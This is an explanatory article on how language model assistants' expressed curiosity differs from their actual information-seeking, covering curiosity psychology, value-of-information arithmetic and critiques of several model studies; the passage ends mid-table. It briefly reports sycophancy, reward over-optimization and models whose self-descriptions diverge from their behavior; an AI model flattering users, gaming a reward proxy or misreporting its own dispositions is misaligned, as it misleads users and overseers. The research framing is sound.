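# Expressed curiosity and information-seeking behavior in language model assistants

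## Curiosity in words and curiosity in action

A language model assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that replies to requests in ordinary language and can often carry out tasks with search, files or code. *Expressed curiosity* is any wording in which an assistant claims or displays interest, such as "I'm intrigued", "what a fascinating problem" or a high self-rating on a curiosity questionnaire. *Information-seeking behavior* is any action that can bring the model information it lacks, such as asking the user, looking something up, running a test or trying an option to see what happens. People who sound curious often act that way too, but an assistant can express curiosity without seeking information, or seek information without expressing curiosity, so anyone who has to judge or train one needs to look at the two separately.

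Suppose a user in London writes: "The call is at 17:00 our time on 14 January. What time should I give the Portland office?" This is an *underspecified request*, meaning that it omits something needed to fulfil it or has more than one possible reading. The call starts at 9:00 in Portland, Oregon, and at noon in Portland, Maine. An assistant might express curiosity but assume the office is in Oregon: "Time zones are such a fascinating tangle! Tell them 9:00 in the morning." It might just ask: "Is that Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine?" Or it might express curiosity and ask: "I love a time-zone puzzle! Is the office in the Oregon Portland or the Maine one?"

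If the office is in Maine, the excited guess would have everyone there join the call three hours early. The plain question and the excited question prevent this equally well. Removing the exclamation from any of these replies doesn't change the outcome, but removing the question leaves the assistant guessing again. A flat "9:00" is exactly as likely to be wrong as the excited version. The exclamation and the question can therefore occur in any combination. Whether they tend to occur together in real models is an empirical question that this example can't settle.

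A *clarifying question* is a question to the user whose answer settles what the user wants or supplies a detail the task needs. "Oregon or Maine?" is one when the user has mentioned Portland. "Shall I add this to your calendar?" is not, because the answer wouldn't tell the assistant which Portland the user means.

### What psychologists mean by curiosity

Most tests of curiosity in language models borrow from the psychology of human curiosity, and two accounts matter most. The older is by Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto. In *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of an article he published in *Science* in 1966, Berlyne (1970) defined curiosity as discomfort caused by a lack of adequate information, which drives an organism to look for the specific information that is missing. Its usual triggers are novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity. He distinguished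 this from diversive exploration, in which a bored animal or person seeks stimulation of almost any kind.

The discomfort part of the definition can be tested. Berlyne's group showed people blurred pictures and let them press a key to see a second picture. In the preliminary results, a sharp version of the same picture, which resolved the blur, was a better reward than a sharp picture of something else. The reward seemed greatest at moderate blur, when viewers can make many guesses but can't confirm any of them.

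Two of Berlyne's experiments come closer to the Portland case. People read literary quotations, each followed by the names of two or three possible authors. Each name had a number beside it, supposedly showing how many of a hundred schoolteachers had picked that author. Readers were more curious when there were three candidates than two, and more curious the more evenly the teachers' votes were spread. Berlyne pointed out that the number of alternatives and the evenness of their probabilities are also the two main determinants of uncertainty in information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver can learn from a message. That link makes it possible to put a number on the value of knowing the answer to a question.

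Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, argued that earlier accounts failed to explain why curiosity can be so intense, why it passes so quickly, and why the answer so often disappoints. He proposed that curiosity is a "cognitively induced deprivation" that arises when someone perceives a gap in what they know or understand. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in their review *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, explain that it works rather like hunger, in that a little information increases it and enough information satisfies it. In support, they cite a study by Kang and colleagues (2009), in which people were least curious about a trivia question when they had no clue or were sure of the answer, and most curious when they had some idea but lacked confidence. Some paid to see an answer that they could have had for free after the session.

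In Loewenstein's account, people become curious only when they perceive a gap in their knowledge. Someone who has never heard of Portland, Maine, has a gap but feels no deprivation, and so has no reason to ask. Something similar can happen in an assistant without any feeling involved. If a user mentions Portland and the assistant's processing fills in Oregon, nothing prompts a question. An assistant may therefore fail to ask because it didn't detect the gap, or because it detected the gap and answered anyway, and these faults probably need different fixes.

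Human curiosity is also a doubtful standard for how an assistant should behave. Kang's participants lost interest when they had no idea of the answer, and Berlyne mentions signs that people search less for information when both uncertainty and stakes are very high. But an assistant most needs to ask when it has no idea what the user wants and mistakes would be serious.

There is a stricter usage as well. Kidd and Hayden describe a common modern view on which curiosity is only the internally motivated kind of information-seeking. On that view, paying a small fee to learn how a gamble will turn out before deciding whether to take it is not curiosity, because the information serves an immediate purpose. Most clarifying questions would fail this test too, since they serve the task. (Researchers who test how models explore uncertain options work with a stricter, computational definition of their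 own.)

Kidd and Hayden find the internal definition appealing but hard to apply, because an observer often can't tell which kind of motivation is behind a behavior. A monkey that performs a task for a chance to look around the room may be curious, or it may expect the view to be useful. A child who picks a risky door may be curious or may just like risk. They prefer a "rough and ready" notion of curiosity as a drive state for information, whatever its source.

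The problem is worse in one respect with a language model. Unlike an animal or a small child, an assistant can produce a fluent explanation of why it asked something, but training shapes the explanation as well as the asking, so the explanation is poor evidence about any inner drive. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, deal with this by using "model curiosity" to mean observable behavior and attributing no internal psychological state to the model. The same restraint applies to every measurement of wording or conduct. Such measurements can show whether and when an assistant seeks information and how much this burdens the user, but not whether anything inside the model resembles wanting to know.

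### When a question is worth asking

*Information gain* is how much an answer reduces uncertainty. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The uncertainty (or entropy) over a set of possible readings is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the readings, where p is the probability of each one. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

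Say an assistant gives probability 0.7 to Oregon and 0.3 to Maine. The entropy is

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits.

If the user's reply settles the matter, no uncertainty remains, and the question yields all 0.88 bits. The same figure can be calculated by averaging the gains from each possible answer, which is useful when a training method needs a score for one particular conversation. If the office turns out to be in Maine, the log-probability (base 2) of the true reading rises from −1.74 to 0, a gain of 1.74 bits. If it turns out to be in Oregon, the gain is only 0.51 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, these gains average 0.88 bits.

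Bits measure how much there is to learn, but not whether learning it helps. The *value of information* measures this as how much better the expected result is with an answer than without it, minus the burden of getting it. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and patience. If the assistant answers at once, its best option is the more likely reading, which yields 0.7 on average. If it asks, it is certain to get the time right, which yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The value of information is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the assistant should ask.

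Now suppose the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, perhaps because earlier messages mentioned the Columbia River. Answering at once yields 0.95 and asking still yields 0.9, so the assistant should answer, even though asking would provide another 0.29 bits of information. With these payoffs, the assistant should ask only when the likelier reading has a probability below 0.9.

Two changes to the example show how much the measures can differ. In the first, a wrong answer is worth −10, as it might be if the request were to delete one of two folders. The uncertainty is the same, but the question is now well worth asking. In the second, the assistant already knows that the office is in Oregon and asks which of two equally likely floors it is on. This question gains as much information as any yes-or-no question can, but it doesn't help the assistant work out the time.

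| Case | Information gain | Expected result if it answers | Expected result if it asks | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Two readings, 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Two readings, 0.95 and 0.05, wrong answer worth −10 | 0.29 bits | 0.45 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| City known, two equally likely floors | 1 bit | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

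Asking about the floor is *over-asking*, which means asking when the answer is already available or would not change what the model should do. Asking "Oregon or Maine?" is also over-asking if the assistant can find the answer in the user's address book. Both the question and the lookup are information-seeking behavior, but the lookup takes less effort from the user.

The arithmetic is easy because the example supplies all the numbers. In practice, someone has to choose the penalty for asking a question, and 0.1 is only an assumption. A person dictating from a car would presumably set it higher. Replies can also be unhelpful. If half of all users answered "the usual one", the expected gain would fall to 0.44 bits and asking would yield 0.75, barely better than guessing.

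Inaccurate probabilities are a more serious worry. An assistant might assign a probability of 0.95 to Oregon in situations where Oregon is right only 70% of the time. Its own estimate justifies answering without asking, but at the true probability it loses 0.2 each time it does so. From outside, it looks the same as an assistant with no tendency to ask. Training it to ask more questions across the board would also make it ask when 0.95 was accurate, so correcting its confidence would be better.

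### How training shapes an assistant's words and actions

Assistants get much of their manner from *preference tuning*, which trains a model towards responses that human raters or judge models prefer. Lambert (2026) describes the basic procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's question. They collect comparisons, typically by showing a rater two replies to the same request and recording which one the rater prefers. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will favor the higher-scoring reply, and a gap of 1 point corresponds to about 73% of comparisons. The assistant then generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make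 high-scoring replies more likely. A *judge model*, a language model that labels or scores another model's responses, can do some or all of the rating. Because the score applies to the whole reply, training reinforces whatever raters like about the excited guess or the plain question about Portland, including its tone. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and that optimizing it too hard causes known problems, including a bias related to reply length. Several research groups have found evidence that this kind of tuning also suppresses questions.

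*Character training* uses the same tools for the narrower purpose of tuning a model towards named traits. Anthropic introduced it with the Claude 3 models, and the announcement that Lambert quotes lists curiosity among the desired traits, along with open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Amanda Askell, who worked on it there, described the steps in an interview that Lambert also quotes. The developers write a description of each trait. The model generates user messages relevant to the trait, writes several replies to each, and ranks its replies by how well they fit the description. These rankings replace human comparisons, although Anthropic says that its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behavior. For curiosity, the ranking depends heavily on how the description is worded. If the description is about delight in ideas, "I love a time-zone puzzle!" should rank high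 whether or not a question follows, but if it is about finding out what one doesn't know, "Oregon or Maine?" should rank first.

Lambert gives an example in which such tuning changed a model's words but not its action. Researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, towards several personalities and asked each version where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one mentioned rivers carving stone, but every version refused, as the original model had. This is a single prompt, and developers train models separately and with some care to refuse drug requests, so a less protected habit, such as asking questions before answering, might well change with the personality. Lambert thinks the public literature has barely explored character training as of mid-2026, and that the effects of this training are often hard to measure on standard benchmarks.

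## Comparing what a model says about its curiosity with what it chooses

In Lambert's steroid example, tuning changed a model's manner but not its refusal. Testing whether tuning also changes how curious a model sounds but not what it chooses requires separate scores for its words and its actions, and a rule for telling the two apart.

In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) gave a model a remark such as "Football matches in Brazil usually come with unique social rituals" and had two volunteers mark whether the reply contained a genuine question. "What are some popular traditions in Brazilian football?" counts as seeking information, while a reply that begins "I'm intrigued by" and then describes fans chanting and singing counts as sharing information, however interested it sounds.

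The researchers wrote 70 remarks, 40 about everyday life and 30 about customs in Brazil, the UK and the Philippines. All were ambiguous, unfinished or surprising enough to invite a follow-up ("Maria refused to shake hands at the event"). They tested three versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The first had no extra training. The second was trained with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, and the third with an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. The training data were real questions from Reddit, and also from Yahoo! Answers for the full fine-tuning. Each question followed a conversational remark that GPT-4o had invented to lead up to it. In the test, every version was told to be "a CURIOUS agent" interested in cultural awareness, but the instruction didn't mention asking questions.

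The version without extra training asked no questions, while the fully fine-tuned version asked in 20% of cases and the adapter version in 75%. The volunteers agreed on about 90% of the labels. Nearly all the replies were on topic, so the lack of questions wasn't due to rambling. Telling a model to be curious evidently changed its wording more than its behavior. The "I'm intrigued by" reply about football came from the version that never asked a question, and the fully fine-tuned version often opened with "I am interested in" and then continued with statements.

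In another part of the same study, the researchers had six models write questions as if they came from people in 18 countries. They compared the style of these questions with that of real ones from Yahoo! Answers, on features such as ambiguity, open-endedness and figures of speech. Llama 3 8B came closest to the human questions and GPT-5 was furthest away, yet Llama 3 8B asked no questions when it wasn't told to.

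However, the 75% may reflect a learned format rather than a sensitivity to missing information, because the adapter was trained on examples in which a question always follows a remark. The test also can't detect over-asking, since all 70 remarks invite a question. When the researchers made the cultural remarks vaguer by removing the country, the adapter version asked in 29 of 30 cases instead of 27, a difference too small to mean much. In one pair of replies, though, the model asked a question only when the country was missing. When a remark about hospitality named the Philippines, it described an aspect of the culture "that fascinates me", but when the remark named no country, it asked the user what was unique about hospitality in their own culture.

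The rule can also be too strict. In one reply, the fully fine-tuned version said it "would like to better understand the social rituals". Many people would take that as a request and start explaining, but the rule gives the reply a zero. A zero is probably right when an assistant needs to find out which Portland the user means, since the user could easily miss a hint. A researcher studying ordinary conversation might prefer to put hints in a separate category.

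### Scoring the words

The easiest way to measure expressed curiosity is to count phrases. A researcher lists expressions such as "I'm intrigued", "fascinating" and "I'd love to know", and records the share of replies that contain at least one. Some matches have to be removed, because "As a curious agent" may only repeat the instruction and "fascinating" may describe somebody else's reaction. A second person then labels the questions without seeing the phrase labels, so that an enthusiastic tone doesn't make a reply look more inquisitive.

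The overall rates of expressed interest and of questions don't show whether the two tend to occur in the same replies. Suppose that 60 of 100 replies contain a phrase expressing interest and 30 contain a genuine question. If 18 replies contain both, the model asks in 30% of the replies with a phrase (18 of 60) and in 30% of those without (12 of 40), so the phrases don't help predict the questions. If 27 replies contain both, the overall rates are the same, but the model asks in 45% of the replies with a phrase and in 7.5% of those without, so the phrases are a useful sign. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea report how often each version asked but not how often each expressed interest. Their study therefore shows that expressed interest and questions don't always occur together, but not how often they occur separately.

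The other common measure is a questionnaire. Researchers can compare its scores with human norms, but it resembles ordinary use less, because an assistant rarely has to rate its own character on a scale of 1 to 7.

### A curiosity scale for models

*Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare such ratings with choices. It uses the Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale Revised, which Kashdan and colleagues published in 2020 for use with people. Despite its name, the scale has six subscales, because the revision split social curiosity in two. It has 24 statements, four per subscale, and respondents rate each one from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 7 ("completely describes me"). One statement is "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn."

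Joyous exploration is pleasure in new knowledge and experience. Deprivation sensitivity is frustration at an unsolved problem and the urge to solve it. This is close to what Loewenstein meant by curiosity. Stress tolerance is confidence in handling the anxiety that new situations bring. Thrill seeking is willingness to take physical, financial and other risks for new experiences. Overt social curiosity is openly finding out about other people, and covert social curiosity is taking an interest in their affairs without approaching them.

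Wang and colleagues gave the scale to nine models 100 times each and compared the averages with published results from about 500 adults. Three of the models show the range:

| Subscale | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyous exploration | 6.58 | 7.00 | 6.08 | 5.03 |
| Deprivation sensitivity | 6.20 | 5.94 | 4.90 | 4.54 |
| Stress tolerance | 4.40 | 3.92 | 3.45 | 5.36 |
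| Thrill seeking | 4.71 | 4.38 | 1.58 | 4.93 |
| Overt social curiosity | 6.25 | 6.01 | 4.88 | 4.86 |
| Covert social curiosity | 5.00 | 5.53 | 2.90 | 4.16 |

On joyous exploration, every model matched or exceeded the human average, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the highest possible rating every time. The researchers describe the models as strong in information seeking and weak in thrill seeking, and they link the weakness to safety training. They didn't compare models before and after safety training, so that explanation is a guess. In their averages, every model except Gemini also falls furthest below humans on stress tolerance, not thrill seeking. GPT-4o is 0.96 points below people on stress tolerance but only 0.22 points below them on thrill seeking.

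Averages alone don't show that the four statements in a subscale measure one thing. For that the researchers used McDonald's omega, the share of the variation in a subscale's total score that comes from a factor common to its items:

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

Here λ is how strongly an item reflects the common factor and θ is the item's leftover variation. If each of four items has a λ of 0.7, then (Σλ)² is 2.8² = 7.84, each θ is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, and omega is 7.84 / (7.84 + 2.04) ≈ 0.79, just below the usual 0.8 threshold for a reliable questionnaire. Omega for the human answers was above 0.8 on all six subscales. For the six models, only 11 of the 36 coefficients were above 0.8. Llama 3 8B had four of these and Gemini had none. Gemini's values ranged from 0.29 to 0.61.

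Wang and colleagues read the low omegas as a sign that the models have no coherent trait underneath their ratings. But the human omegas come from differences among hundreds of people, so they reflect whether someone who rates one item high tends to rate the others high too. The model omegas appear to come from repeated runs of one model, where the differences are mostly sampling noise. A model that gave each item nearly the same rating every time, with small random variations, would get a low omega despite being very consistent. DeepSeek's omega of 1.000 for joyous exploration is no more informative, because its ratings didn't vary at all and the formula has no meaningful value without variation.

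### Three games

Self-ratings are sensitive to wording, so Wang and colleagues adapted one behavioral task for each of three broad dimensions: information seeking, thrill seeking and social curiosity.

The information-seeking task is a missing-letter game from a study by Singh and Manjaly. The model sees a nine-letter word with two or four letters missing and fills in the gaps to earn a bonus. It doesn't learn whether its guess was right. When the guess is wrong, it can choose whether to see the answer, and the score depends on how strongly it prefers to see it. The task used 60 words, each repeated ten times.

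The sample item is A\_\_I\_A\_LE. According to the instructions, only one answer is correct, but "available", "admirable" and "advisable" all fit. If the three were equally likely, a model would face log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A model that comes up with only "available" would have no reason to look at the answer. The reply options make refusals harder to interpret because they combine wanting the answer with knowing it. A model can refuse the answer only by choosing "Not very need, I may know the answer" or "No need, I know the answer". Since the model gets this choice after guessing wrong, a refusal may show overconfidence rather than a lack of interest.

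It is also unclear whether the model is penalized for looking. In the main text, the researchers say the reveal does not affect any reward, so they treat choosing it as evidence of an intrinsic desire to reduce uncertainty. But in the prompt printed in the appendix, they warn the model that it will "lose part of your bonus" if it looks. Either way, the answer arrives too late to improve the guess and has no use in the rest of the game. By the calculation in the previous section, the value of information is zero, or negative if there is a penalty. An assistant trained to ask only when the answer helps should therefore decline to look. High scores here may be a reasonable sign of curiosity in the strict, internally motivated sense that Kidd and Hayden describe, but they are weak evidence of whether a model would ask a user for a detail it needs.

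For thrill seeking, the researchers adapted a game that Jirout and Klahr had designed for children. The model imagines sitting in a submarine with two windows. Behind a window there may be one known fish, one of two to six possible kinds, or a fish about which the model has no information. The model opens one window per round, later rounds depend on its earlier choices, and the score adds up the uncertainty of the windows it picks. Nothing is at stake, and the model never sees a fish. (In bandit tasks, by contrast, trying an uncertain option can teach a model which option pays best.)

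This game may not measure thrill seeking. The scale defines that trait as a willingness to take physical or financial risks, and looking at a fish behind glass involves neither. Jirout and Klahr built the game to study children's scientific curiosity. If the game measures information seeking instead, the results look quite different, because most models fell below humans on it but rated their own joyous exploration above the human level.

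The task for social curiosity is a ten-round chat with a stranger, adapted from a study by Hartung and Renner. A second language model plays the stranger with a randomly assigned personality type (Grok-3 according to the main text, GPT-4 according to the appendix). The score is the number of questions the tested model asks about the stranger. The tested model then guesses which of 16 types the stranger was assigned, and the researchers counted only the conversations in which it guessed correctly. They did this to exclude aimless questioning, but it also excludes conversations in which the model asked good questions and then guessed wrong. They ran the experiment ten times, so a model that often guessed wrong may have had few conversations left to count. The score also doesn't separate interest in the stranger from the habit of ending a chat turn with a question, a distinction that Borah and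 colleagues try to draw in their 2026 taxonomy.

### Do the ratings and choices agree?

Wang and colleagues report that models generally scored higher on information seeking and social curiosity than on thrill seeking, both in a questionnaire and in games. They take this agreement as support for adapting psychological instruments to language models.

The agreement is between group profiles. No correlation is given between a model's rating on a dimension and its score in the matching game, and a shared profile doesn't imply one. Suppose three models rate themselves 6.6, 6.0 and 5.4 for information seeking, and reveal the answer in 50%, 60% and 70% of cases, respectively. The group seems consistent because all three have high ratings and look at the answer fairly often. But the model with the highest rating looks least often, so anyone who used the ratings to choose the most inquisitive model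 would pick the wrong one.

The profile is also weak evidence. With only three dimensions, the same dimension would come last on both measures a third of the time even if the measures were unrelated. The games also use different units (wanting to see an answer, total uncertainty and number of questions), so whether a model is more curious in one game than in another depends on how the researchers put those units on a common scale.

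There is a further problem in the comparison with humans. The researchers state that the effect sizes for thrill seeking are consistently negative, meaning that every model falls below people. Their chart of effect sizes has positive values for two models. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation can't turn a negative difference into a positive one, so the chart and the averages can't both be right. Dividing each difference by the human standard deviation reproduces 44 of the 48 printed values to within 0.05. The last row below is one of those, and the other rows are the four exceptions:

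| Model and subscale | Model average minus human average | Divided by human standard deviation | Value in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, thrill seeking | −0.22 | −0.15 | +0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thrill seeking | −0.55 | −0.38 | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, deprivation sensitivity | +1.40 | +1.07 | +3.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, overt social curiosity | +1.15 | +0.83 | +1.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B, thrill seeking | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

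The 3.36 can't be right on this calculation, because even the highest possible average, 7, would give only 1.88. Most likely, a few values in the chart are mistakes or come from a different run. If the averages are correct, every model rates itself below people on thrill seeking, as the researchers claim. But the gap for GPT-4o is only about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small for a difference they call "noticeable".

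### Is there a trait behind the ratings?

Wang and colleagues find that models' ratings and choices agree, but deny that this agreement reflects an intrinsic trait of curiosity. These claims are compatible because a model could learn a human-like pattern in both its ratings and its choices from human text. Besides the omega coefficients, they give two reasons for their denial, both from experiments on Qwen2.5-7B.

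First, a single sentence in the prompt can change the ratings. When the prompt began with "You are a curious student", the model's scores on all the subscales differed substantially from those it gave when told to play a human with no emotions. This certainly means that a questionnaire score belongs to a model together with its prompt, and that anyone who reports the score should report the prompt too. The difference is weaker evidence against the model having a trait of curiosity, because a curious person playing an emotionless character will also fill in the form differently. The better test is whether the model's choices change along with its ratings.

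Their other reason is where in the model the rating appears. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens shows what the model would output if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The curiosity scores stayed near zero until the last four layers and then rose sharply. The researchers infer that curiosity is shaped late and isn't a signal that drives the whole computation. However, the lowest rating on the scale is 1, so a score near zero can't be a low rating. Presumably the earlier layers contained no readable rating yet. Answers to many questions, including ones unrelated to curiosity, might become readable only near the end. Without running the same analysis on something like a simple sum, the researchers can't tell whether the late rise reflects a missing trait or an ordinary delay in putting an answer into words.

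The study offers no good evidence of a stable inner trait, but its arguments don't rule one out. For most practical purposes, it is more useful to ask whether the ratings predict what a model does.

### When the self-description changes and the behavior doesn't

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, examined that question for broader personality traits. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models a questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. The same models then did tasks that measure risk-taking, social bias, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. In the risk task, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. The researchers used human studies to decide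 which direction to expect for each link. They expected, for example, that models reporting more self-regulation would take fewer risks.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction seen in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance. None of the tasks measures curiosity. The trait closest to curiosity is openness, and its links with less stereotyping and less sycophancy usually had the expected sign but were rarely significant.

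The result doesn't strictly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues compared average profiles across dimensions, while Han and colleagues looked at whether a model's behavior shifts when its self-description does. A model might have a human-looking average profile and still fail the second test. That test is also hard to pass because instruction tuning makes self-ratings much steadier, as Han and colleagues found, and a rating that barely moves has little variation for behavior to match.

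Their persona experiment avoids this problem by deliberately changing the ratings. The researchers prompted models to be agreeable, then tried to tell from the answers alone whether a model had received that prompt. They could do so from the self-ratings. In one analysis, self-rated agreeableness had a coefficient of 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. Sycophantic behavior had a coefficient of 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03, no better than chance. One of the three ways of writing the persona significantly affected sycophancy, but the effect was much smaller (0.32). A self-regulation persona likewise raised self-rated self-regulation but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

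Self-descriptions may match behavior more closely in larger models. Han and colleagues found that links between the two ran in the same direction as in humans in 68% of cases for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, counting links that were not statistically significant. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance. The researchers tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The gap between self-description and behavior could therefore be narrower in newer systems, and a developer would have to measure it again for each one.

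The Llama model that received the "CURIOUS agent" prompt fits the same pattern, since it expressed interest but asked no questions. A prompt works better when it names the behavior as well as the character. Wang and colleagues told models to act as a "smart and curious student" and encouraged them to ask and answer their own questions while reasoning. On DetectBench, a set of puzzles with clues hidden in a long text, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 38.2% with no special prompt, 42.8% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and 45.2% with the curious prompt, which used about twice as many tokens (units of text) as the step-by-step one. Training on this style of reasoning helped more, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 40.3% to 64.0%, compared with 54.5% after training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

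Borah, Jin and Mihalcea did something similar with questions about cultural norms. Having models generate and answer sub-questions raised accuracy on all three of their benchmarks. On one, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 56.2% when the adapter version wrote the questions and the original model answered them. Although these gains are useful, the models were questioning themselves. This can help a model recall something it already knows or notice a clue it overlooked, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as where the Portland office is. Self-questioning therefore doesn't count as information-seeking behavior, even though it looks more like curiosity than anything else in these studies.

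### People's ratings of themselves

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet, but the human figures in these studies don't establish how closely people's stated curiosity matches their behavior. Wang and colleagues took their human data from separate published experiments, so the adults who filled in the questionnaire weren't the ones who played the submarine game. The study therefore has no human correlation between questionnaire answers and choices in the game to compare with a model's.

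People's general ratings of their curiosity can also mislead. Whatley and colleagues (2025, *PLOS ONE*) found that older adults rated their general curiosity lower than younger adults did, but were more interested in the answers to specific trivia questions. Using the general ratings to predict which age group would be more interested in the answers would have given the wrong result. Interest in an answer was also self-reported, and a difference between age groups doesn't show that the two measures are unrelated within individuals. But the finding is a good reason to measure interest in a particular missing fact as well as general curiosity.

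Researchers can do the same with an assistant. In the missing-letter game, a researcher could ask for the probability that the guess is right and, separately, for a rating of interest in the answer, before offering the reveal. The researcher could then tell whether a model that declines the reveal was already confident in its guess or declined despite being uncertain. In half of the games, the revealed word could also help with a later puzzle. With the Portland request, the researcher could ask for the interest rating in one copy of the conversation and, in another, check whether the assistant asks which Portland the user means. In a single conversation, asking for the rating might prompt the assistant to ask that question.

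## Sorting an assistant's questions by their purpose

In the Portland conversation, a researcher knows which question to look for. Most conversations have no question identified in advance, and the easy alternative is to count question marks. An assistant that ends every reply with "Would you like me to continue?" would then get a perfect score, although it learns almost nothing from the answer. The count also includes questions the assistant isn't asking the user, such as the items in a quiz the user requested, and misses requests without a question mark, such as "Let me know which Portland you mean."

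Borah and colleagues instead sort questions by purpose. They call a question *curiosity-oriented* if it invites explanation, reflection or alternatives, rather than only moving the task or chat along. They applied this distinction to four public collections of conversations. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT contain exchanges between people and models. In OASST1, people also wrote the assistant's side, so it shows how people ask questions when they play an assistant.

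### Twelve types of question

The sorting starts with a program that splits each reply into sentences and keeps any with a question mark or wording such as "which" or "could you". It discards obvious artifacts, including questions inside code, quizzes and fictional dialogue. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, then reads each remaining question along with the user's previous message and the full reply. It decides whether the assistant is really asking the user something and, if so, picks a type:

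| Group | Type | What the question is after | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-oriented | Information-gap | Missing knowledge that would deepen understanding | "What problem does it solve?" |
| | Causal-explanatory | Why or how something happens | "Why did this happen?" |
| | Exploratory-broadening | Other interpretations or directions | "What else might explain this?" |
| | Reflective-metacognitive | The user's own assumptions, evidence or doubts | "What assumptions are you making?" |
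| | Perspective-taking | Somebody else's view | "How might they interpret this?" |
| | Counterfactual-hypothetical | What would follow if something changed | "What if the context changed?" |
| Non-curiosity | Context request | A detail the task needs | "What topic should this be about?" |
| | Clarification repair | The meaning of something unclear | "What do you mean by X?" |
| | Task management | Format, length, tone or tools | "What format should I use?" |
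| | Engagement maintenance | Whether to keep going | "Would you like me to continue?" |
| Problematic | Privacy probing | Sensitive personal information | "Can you share personal details?" |
| | Leading or steering | Agreement with a particular answer | "Isn't this clearly best?" |

Suppose a user writes: "Draft an email telling my team that our weekly meeting is moving to Friday." By these definitions, six possible questions sort as follows:

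| Question | Type |
|---|---|
| "What time on Friday?" | Context request |
| "Should it sound formal or casual?" | Task management |
| "How might people who don't work Fridays take this?" | Perspective-taking |
| "What would happen if you met every two weeks instead?" | Counterfactual-hypothetical |
| "Would you like to hear more about running meetings?" | Engagement maintenance |
| "Why are you moving it?" | Causal-explanatory or context request |

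The last question is hard to classify. It has the form of a causal question, but the assistant may only be collecting a reason to put in the email. The assistant's next reply would show which it was. If the reason appears in the email, the question was a context request, and if a discussion follows about whether Friday solves the problem, it was closer to curiosity. The judge doesn't see that reply, so it has to guess.

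The same difficulty affects information-gap questions, which are usually the most common curiosity-oriented type. Borah and colleagues count a question as curious if it asks about evidence, goals or constraints that would change how to interpret the topic, but not if it asks for a file, a length or another required input. But the prompt they print for the judge has a single label for missing information, defined as facts or context "needed to continue". Presumably the judge distinguishes the two kinds of question when it separately decides whether a question is curious, so a small shift in that judgment could reclassify many questions.

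To check the judge, three people labeled 260 questions between them. They agreed with it in 92% of cases about whether a question was curiosity-oriented. Some agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa of 0.82 implies chance agreement of about 56%, so the judge did much better than chance. The three people agreed with one another only 80% of the time on the 20 questions they all labeled. Twenty questions are too few to show that people agree with the judge more than with each other, but the result suggests that the distinction isn't obvious to people either.

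One of the paper's examples looks doubtful. A user asks for a simpler account of consciousness and redness, and the reply includes "How, then, did redness come to exist?" This is labeled causal-explanatory curiosity, but the question sounds like a writer setting up the next paragraph. The researchers told the judge to watch for rhetorical questions, but it may still have missed some.

### How common curiosity-oriented questions are

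Borah and colleagues describe curiosity-oriented questions as rare, at 17–28% of all questions. Their detailed counts give 17–26%, and these percentages include candidate questions that the judge threw out as artifacts. Dividing by the questions it kept gives higher figures:

| Collection | Candidates | Kept as real questions | Curiosity-oriented | Share of candidates | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
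| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 26.2% | 38.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
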